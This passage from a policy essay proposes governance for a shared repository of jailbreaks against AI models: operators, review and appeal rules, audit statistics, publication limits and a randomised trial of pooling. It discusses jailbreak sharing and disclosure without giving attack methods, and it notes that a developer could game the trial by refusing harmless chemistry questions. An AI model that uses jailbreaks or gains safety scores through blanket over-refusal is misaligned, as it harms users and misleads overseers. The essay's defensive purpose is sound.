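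One participant thought that not using these databases probably carried even larger risks to human rights, particularly for children. The Initiative concludes that governments may have a role, but that clear rules and safeguards should limit it. It suggests blocking bulk downloads and publishing the conditions under which an operator accepts or rejects official requests. Under its privacy notice, the Forum will disclose personal data in response to valid legal process or when it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. A repository could adopt both conditions and add a rule that officials may ask about a particular case but never search the whole collection.

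### Telling the police about a user

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 drew attention to what developers do after banning someone. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. It had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. A report might not have prevented the attack, since the police would still have needed grounds to act. But the case shows that whether the police learn of a possible threat can depend on a threshold that a company sets for itself.

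A lower threshold would catch more dangerous people, but it would also send police to the homes of many harmless ones. In the earlier illustrative example, fewer than one in thirteen automated flags was correct. Forwarding every flag would swamp the police with false reports, so staff need to read the conversations first.

Developers are fairly free to report a serious threat to the authorities. The Stored Communications Act lets a service disclose messages to them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The GDPR's preamble recognises a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, though it is less clear that a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

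These provisions give less support to a standing list of banned users. A police officer who receives a report can investigate, ask a judge for a warrant and find out that the suspected murderer is a crime novelist. Another AI developer can do little except monitor or close her account. Her name could also stay on the list for years after the police had lost interest.

There is still a case for warning other developers about someone who has made a specific threat and may continue planning with another chatbot. The first developer should tell the police directly, because an emergency can't wait for a repository to process an entry. If it also warns competitors, it should warn only those that could realistically have the same user, attach the evidence and set a date for deleting it. Each recipient should then decide for itself whether to act, since an agreement that everyone will ban the user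 could count as a boycott.

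## The oversight a shared repository would need

The operator of a jailbreak repository would decide which developers to warn, how long they had to fix a flaw and what to do when someone disputed an entry. Any written safeguards would depend on whether the operator was willing to apply them to its own members.

### Who should run it

The Frontier Model Forum could start running a repository soonest, because its members have already signed a sharing agreement and exchanged collections of jailbreaks. But it is an industry association, so it works for the companies whose failures it would record. The Tech Coalition has the same structure, and every member of its board works for a member company. If one developer graded a jailbreak of its own model too leniently, the others might say nothing, because they could want the same leniency later. The Forum's agreement also covers only member firms,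 so an outside researcher would have to persuade one of them to submit a finding.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the job to an independent clearing house with four functions:

1. It would accept reports from users and researchers all year, after checking who they were.
2. It would grade every jailbreak on one scale, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers were really dangerous.
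3. It would warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, allow a limited period for a fix, and help developers share defences, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
4. After that period it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from the developers' money, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

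Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which already handles AI flaws reported through FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre can also give a flaw a public identification number, so that firms whose products are built on the same AI model can find out about it.

A single point of contact would save researchers a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. The form in their tool, FLARE-AI, has just six compulsory fields, but when the tool came out in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly.

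A clearing house can't force a developer to fix anything, though it can publish how long the developer takes. It would also need money from the companies it graded, and one of them might threaten to stop paying after a bad grade, so developers should commit several years' funding in advance.

After the Fable 5 shutdown, the plan to warn governments at the same time as developers may be the hardest part to win support for. The clearing house could tell officials how severe a jailbreak was and when to expect a fix, but withhold the method unless the developer missed the deadline.

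A charity with legal standing, such as NCMEC, is the best operator for reports involving child sexual abuse images, because NCMEC can lawfully receive images that a clearing house could not hold. A Tech Coalition working group has designed a template for reporting AI-generated ones, with space for the prompt and the output. FLARE-AI does not accept such material. Its first step includes a question about it and directs people to the authorities.

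Most other jailbreaks are lawful to possess, so the operator of a repository for them would gain little from a status like NCMEC's and might face the same constitutional complications. Techdirt notes that companies can indicate on NCMEC's reporting form which files they have reviewed, which affects what NCMEC may open without a warrant.

A public body could add intelligence about attackers that no company has, but its responsibilities can change quickly. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) gave the US Treasury secretary 30 days to form a voluntary AI clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, and CyberScoop reported that, according to the administration, the clearinghouse was already receiving intelligence and prioritising patches. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity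 vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not said which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

A repository of working jailbreaks needs an operator that will still be responsible for them in five years. In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse, were overblown, though they expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had a part in Gold Eagle, but by October the agency had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

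The independent clearing house is the best of the four for most jailbreaks, because it can accept reports from anyone and has no product to protect. NCMEC should handle attempts to generate child abuse images. The Forum's members can keep exchanging jailbreaks while someone builds the clearing house, but they should let outsiders do the grading and auditing from the start.

### Rules for adding entries

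The operator of an AI repository should publish its inclusion rule and give, say, 60 days' notice of any change, to avoid the suspicion that GIFCT's changes of scope aroused. The notice should include an example of something the new wording would add and a similar example it would still exclude. Anyone should be able to comment, and the operator should publish its reasons for the final decision.

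A new kind of attack might require a response in less than 60 days. The operator could create a temporary category that lapsed after 90 days unless it had completed the full process. By contrast, GIFCT's exception for the Christchurch video became a general procedure within weeks.

Each entry also needs a second reviewer, who might have kept the Colombian police cartoon out of Meta's bank of banned images. A second opinion is useful only if the reviewer forms it independently.

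Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, tested this with three Dutch police experts, who classified 2,031 images and videos from child abuse cases. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.893 when they could see earlier verdicts and 0.670 when they couldn't. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If each expert had called half the items illegal, those scores would mean agreement on about 95% and 84% of them.

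Some of the extra agreement probably came from reviewers being influenced by a colleague's verdict. Seeing an earlier verdict can also help, for example when the first reviewer has recognised the background from a known series of images. The second reviewer should therefore record a verdict before reading the first reviewer's notes, and the two should then discuss any difference. An entry should stay out of the repository until they agree.

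Adding a third reviewer exposed disagreement in 8% of the cases, so calling one in only when the first two disagree would miss some doubtful entries. Reviewing every entry three times would be expensive, and the experts whom Rottier and colleagues interviewed preferred to vary the number of reviews with the difficulty of the case. An AI repository could reserve the third review for entries that contain account details, because mistakes in these could cause people to lose their accounts.

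### Rules for taking entries out

An expiry date would stop entries from outlasting the evidence for them, as some of GIFCT's hashes have. A jailbreak entry could expire a year after it last worked on any member's model, unless a new test showed it worked again. Account details should expire much sooner.

Lantern limits how long it keeps each type of data. In 2024, companies removed 21,504 signals from it, either because a signal had reached its limit or because the company decided it no longer belonged there. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each removed signal. This protects privacy, but nobody can tell from the total how many signals were mistakes. Recording a one-word reason for each removal would fix this without keeping anyone's personal data.

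Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it from Lantern. If that company is slow or stubborn, others have to keep ignoring a signal they know is wrong. The operator of an AI repository should be able to withdraw any entry, and the withdrawal should have four consequences:

- Every member deletes its copy within five working days and confirms that it has done so.
- Members reverse any refusal rule or account restriction that relied on the entry.
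- They leave the entry out when they next train a classifier.
- The contributor checks its other entries for the same mistake.

NCMEC took less than five working days to remove the 59 doubtful items that Concentrix found in its list, so the deadline is realistic for deleting copies. Retraining a classifier takes longer. Members would need to record which entries they used to train each version so that they could find out which classifiers a bad entry had affected.

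### Appeals by users and researchers

One wrong entry in a shared repository could lead three companies to close a person's accounts in the same week, and that person may not know the closures had a single cause. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) warned that companies might penalise users for something they had done on another service, without notice or a usable appeal. BSR thought wrongful accusations were more likely against several groups, including gay and transgender people, sex workers and speakers of languages that companies moderate poorly.

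Lantern's members must let users appeal and have a way to remove signals that turn out not to belong. But a user can win an appeal at one company while the signal stays in the database, because a different company uploaded it. Meta had the same problem with the Colombian cartoon, even though it controlled both the appeals and the bank.

A member that restricts an account because of a shared entry should tell the user so, unless doing so would endanger an investigation. The user should be able to make one appeal to the operator, which would mark the entry as disputed for every member while it reviewed the appeal.

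Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between users and social media companies, rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed post. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three-quarters of the centre's decisions went against the platform. That total is a poor measure of how often platforms are wrong, because it includes default rulings as well as cases where the centre reviewed the post and disagreed with the platform. A shared repository should still copy the default rule, with the operator deleting a disputed entry if the contributor can't produce evidence for it.

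Researchers also need a way to appeal, because a developer can grade a serious finding as trivial. As long as developers grade reports themselves, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to be able to change the grade. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in its published statistics. A clearing house can also make mistakes, so a researcher who disputes its grade should get a second assessment from someone who did not work on the first.

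### Limits on reuse

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for safety or security. A repository should state explicitly that this bars members from using another company's entries in advertising, passing account details to employers or insurers, or keeping a copy after leaving.

A shared repository would need a separate rule for government requests. Under a policy adopted in 2024, Tech Coalition staff reject official requests for Lantern data whenever possible, answer only when the law requires it, and disclose as little as they can. BSR reports that participating companies must also tell the Coalition within 14 days about any official request or attempt to gain access. Three companies reported requests in 2024.

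No rule should stop a member from warning officials about an imminent danger. But when Amazon's chief executive took the Fable 5 jailbreak to the White House, this led to a dispute over whether Anthropic had been given a fair chance to fix it. A member that reports a flaw in another developer's model to the authorities should have to send that developer the same evidence on the same day.

### What became of BSR's advice on Lantern

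BSR carried out its assessment between April and August 2023 and made 19 recommendations. When the Tech Coalition announced Lantern that November, it said it had already implemented nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. The coalition's report on 2024 shows the outcomes of some of the main recommendations.

| BSR's advice | Position by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Train members' staff and enforce the rules | Adopted. Of 26 companies, 25 passed the annual check, and the other had to leave |
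| Vet new members | Adopted. Applicants must confirm that they have staff to review signals |
| Prepare for government requests | Adopted |
| Limit how long data stays in the database | Adopted |
| Consider admitting other industries | Adopted as a trial with payment companies |
| Publish the number of unsubstantiated signals and wrongful account removals | The report gives neither figure |
| Investigate outside audits and access for researchers | Not in place. Lantern remained closed to researchers |

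The Coalition adopted advice about managing its members more readily than advice that would let outsiders judge the results. It had promised only to explore whether privacy law would allow audits or researcher access. BSR gave it little help with this, because the explanation under that recommendation is about who can report videos on Twitch and apparently came from a different assessment.

Expelling a company shows that the annual check can have consequences. But companies supply most of the evidence themselves, through a survey and an assessment of how they protect data. BSR found that most participants reviewed signals by hand, while others might act on them automatically, against the Coalition's guidance. A survey may not catch a company that does this but denies it.

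BSR's work is no substitute for an audit, as its disclaimer makes clear. The Tech Coalition commissioned the assessment and kept BSR on as an adviser through 2024, and GIFCT had paid for BSR's earlier assessment. These arrangements are normal for consultants, and BSR criticised both clients. But an auditor needs more independence from the operator. Someone other than the operator should choose the auditor, which should be free to publish its findings without the operator's approval.

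### How much a clean audit proves

If an auditor checks 3,000 random entries and finds no mistakes, the repository may still contain thousands. Let *p* be the share of entries that are wrong. The chance that 3,000 random entries are all correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time comes from:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

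The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the entries are wrong. A database of 2.3 million entries, roughly the size of GIFCT's, could still contain up to about 2,300 mistakes. The 0.1% limit rises if the auditor finds any errors.

| Errors in 3,000 entries | Upper limit on the error rate | Possible wrong entries in 2.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 2,300 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 3,600 |
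| 3 | 0.26% | 5,900 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 13,000 |

NCMEC's list is a useful comparison because Concentrix checked all of it. The 59 exceptions it found were 0.011% of the list. A random sample of 3,000 entries would have had a 72% chance of containing none of them. To show that an error rate is below 0.01%, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 entries and find no mistakes. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours. A new AI repository might have only a few thousand entries, in which case the auditor could check them all.

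These limits assume that the auditor recognises every mistake. If the auditor misses half of the mistakes, finding none in a sample of 3,000 only rules out error rates above 0.2%, or 4,600 wrong entries in GIFCT's case. The operator's oversight board could measure the share the auditor misses by planting known mistakes in the sample.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one category. Suppose a repository has 100,000 entries, 1,000 of them about biology, and 100 of the biology entries are harmless questions from students. If every other entry is correct, the overall error rate is 0.1%, but one biology entry in ten is wrong. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 biology entries. The auditor should therefore sample each category separately, and each major language too, because BSR expected more mistakes in languages where companies have fewer moderators.

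Auditors should sample matches as well. One bad entry that matches 10,000 ordinary conversations can do more harm than 1,000 bad entries that match nothing, and a correct entry can still produce wrong matches. For each sampled match, auditors would need to see the conversation, with the user's personal details removed, and what the member did in response.

### What to publish without helping attackers

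BSR acknowledged that transparency about Lantern could help offenders manipulate it, expose companies to legal scrutiny and attract governments that wanted the data. It proposed publishing some information and showing the rest only to selected people. An AI repository could show the public its inclusion rule and yearly figures, let vetted researchers study jailbreaks that developers had fixed, and give auditors access to everything. The Tech Coalition already does something similar with Lantern's labels, publishing many of their names and definitions but withholding the examples of how offenders behave.

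BSR cites GIFCT as evidence that openness works, claiming that its explanations and detailed reports helped win stakeholders' trust. That assessment is generous, because GIFCT still has no independent audit of its entries, and published figures are only convincing if someone outside the organisation can check them.

The operator should publish at least these six each year:

| Figure | What readers could learn | How it could mislead |
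|---|---|---|
| Entries added and removed, by category | Whether the scope is widening | Duplicates can inflate the total |
| Matches, by category | Whether members use the entries | A loose threshold produces more matches |
| Share of matches that a person reviewed before the member acted | Whether members check before blocking people | Reviewers may spend only seconds on each |
| Reversals, with reasons | How entries and matches go wrong | Users can't appeal if they don't know what happened |
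| Time to fix, by developer and severity | Who acts on warnings | An average can hide very slow fixes |
| Government requests to the operator and its members | How much official pressure there is | Informal requests may go uncounted |

Reversals matter because they can change how a reported total should be read. Amazon's figure of more than a million apparent abuse images looked like a major discovery until the company published how many reports it had withdrawn.

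The operator should also publish the median time to fix and the times for the slowest tenth of fixes, because an average can hide long delays. Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* reports that platforms took about three days on average to remove content after notices from NCMEC in 2024. If nine platforms each took one day and a tenth took 21, the average would still be three days.

An attacker could use these times to pick the slowest developer, which is a reason to delay publishing them by some months. It isn't a good reason to withhold them altogether, because safety testers already publish rankings of how easily each model breaks. A developer whose times look bad can also improve them.

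### A trial that would show whether pooling works

Even a well-run repository might not protect anyone. The Tech Coalition sensibly tests new schemes before expanding them, but its pilots have lacked a comparison group. For example, it admitted payment companies to Lantern permanently without publishing an estimate of how many of the trial's investigations those companies would have opened anyway.

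An AI repository could find out by releasing entries at different times. Suppose the operator has 200 jailbreaks that work on developer B's model and that B did not contribute. It draws lots, sends B 100 of them immediately and holds back the other 100 for 60 days. On day 60, before releasing the second group, an outside tester tries new variants of all 200 on B's current model. The results might look like this:

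| | Sent immediately | Held for 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Worked at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Still work on day 60 | 20 | 35 |
| Blocked by day 60 | 80 | 65 |

Without the second group, the operator could boast that B had blocked 80% of the jailbreaks it received. But B also blocked 65% of those it had not received, through its own monitoring and ordinary updates. The gain from pooling is the difference, 15 percentage points. With 100 jailbreaks in each group, the 95% confidence interval is:

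0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) = 0.15 ± 0.12

The true gain could be anywhere from 3 to 27 points. With 400 in each group, the margin of error would shrink to about 6 points either way.

The operator should randomly assign whole families of jailbreaks, so that related ones stay in the same group. Otherwise, B might receive one role-playing trick and learn from it to block a similar one in the delayed group. Both tricks would then fail on day 60, and the comparison would understate the benefit of pooling. The operator would also need more jailbreaks than the simple formula suggests, because members of a family tend to succeed or fail together.

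The tester should not know which group a jailbreak belongs to, and B should not see the test variants in advance. The tester should also send B's model a fixed set of harmless requests before and after each release, because B could get a perfect score by refusing all questions about chemistry, including harmless ones.

Running the trial with several developers would show whether those with strong safeguards gain more than those with weak ones. The operator should report each developer's results separately, since an average could hide a large benefit to one of them.

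Withholding warnings for an experiment is uncomfortable, so the operator should exclude from the trial any jailbreak that could help someone cause mass deaths and send it to every affected developer immediately. The operator should also end the delay for any other jailbreak as soon as someone uses it in a serious attack. For the rest, the trial may do very little harm. If staff can prepare only 20 entries a week for release, some have to wait anyway, and drawing lots is a fair way to choose the order.

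Because the trial leaves out the most dangerous jailbreaks, its result might not apply to them. The trial would also measure how well members' models resist attack, which is easier to measure than how many people are spared harm. Better resistance may not prevent harm, because an attacker who fails on B's model may succeed on another.

### What should end the programme

Before the trial, the members should decide and publish the smallest gain that would justify the repository's risks. They might choose 10 percentage points. If 29% of the early jailbreaks and 30% of the delayed ones still worked on day 60, with 400 in each group, the confidence interval for the gain would run from about −5 to 7 points. Even the top of that interval would be below 10, so the programme should end.

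With only 100 in each group, the same result would give an interval from about −12 to 14 points, which is too wide to show whether pooling helps. The operator could then extend the trial once. If the result was still unclear, the repository should close, because its leaks and wrong refusals would do real harm without a proven benefit. If pooling worked for cyberattacks but not for fraud, the operator should keep the cyberattack records and delete the fraud records.

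Three other findings should stop the programme, whatever its effect on jailbreaks:

- The share of harmless requests that members refuse rises by more than an agreed amount, and removing entries doesn't bring it back down.
- A severe jailbreak leaks from the repository before developers have fixed it, and an outside investigator concludes that the operator can't prevent another leak.
- Two audits in a row find an error rate above the agreed limit.

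An independent board should make the final decision on whether to keep the repository running, since the members will have spent money on it and may enjoy the credit for belonging to it. The founding agreement should set a closing date, perhaps three years after launch, that applies unless the board votes to continue. If the repository closed, members would delete their copies, the auditor would check that they had, and the operator would keep only the published figures and the trial results.
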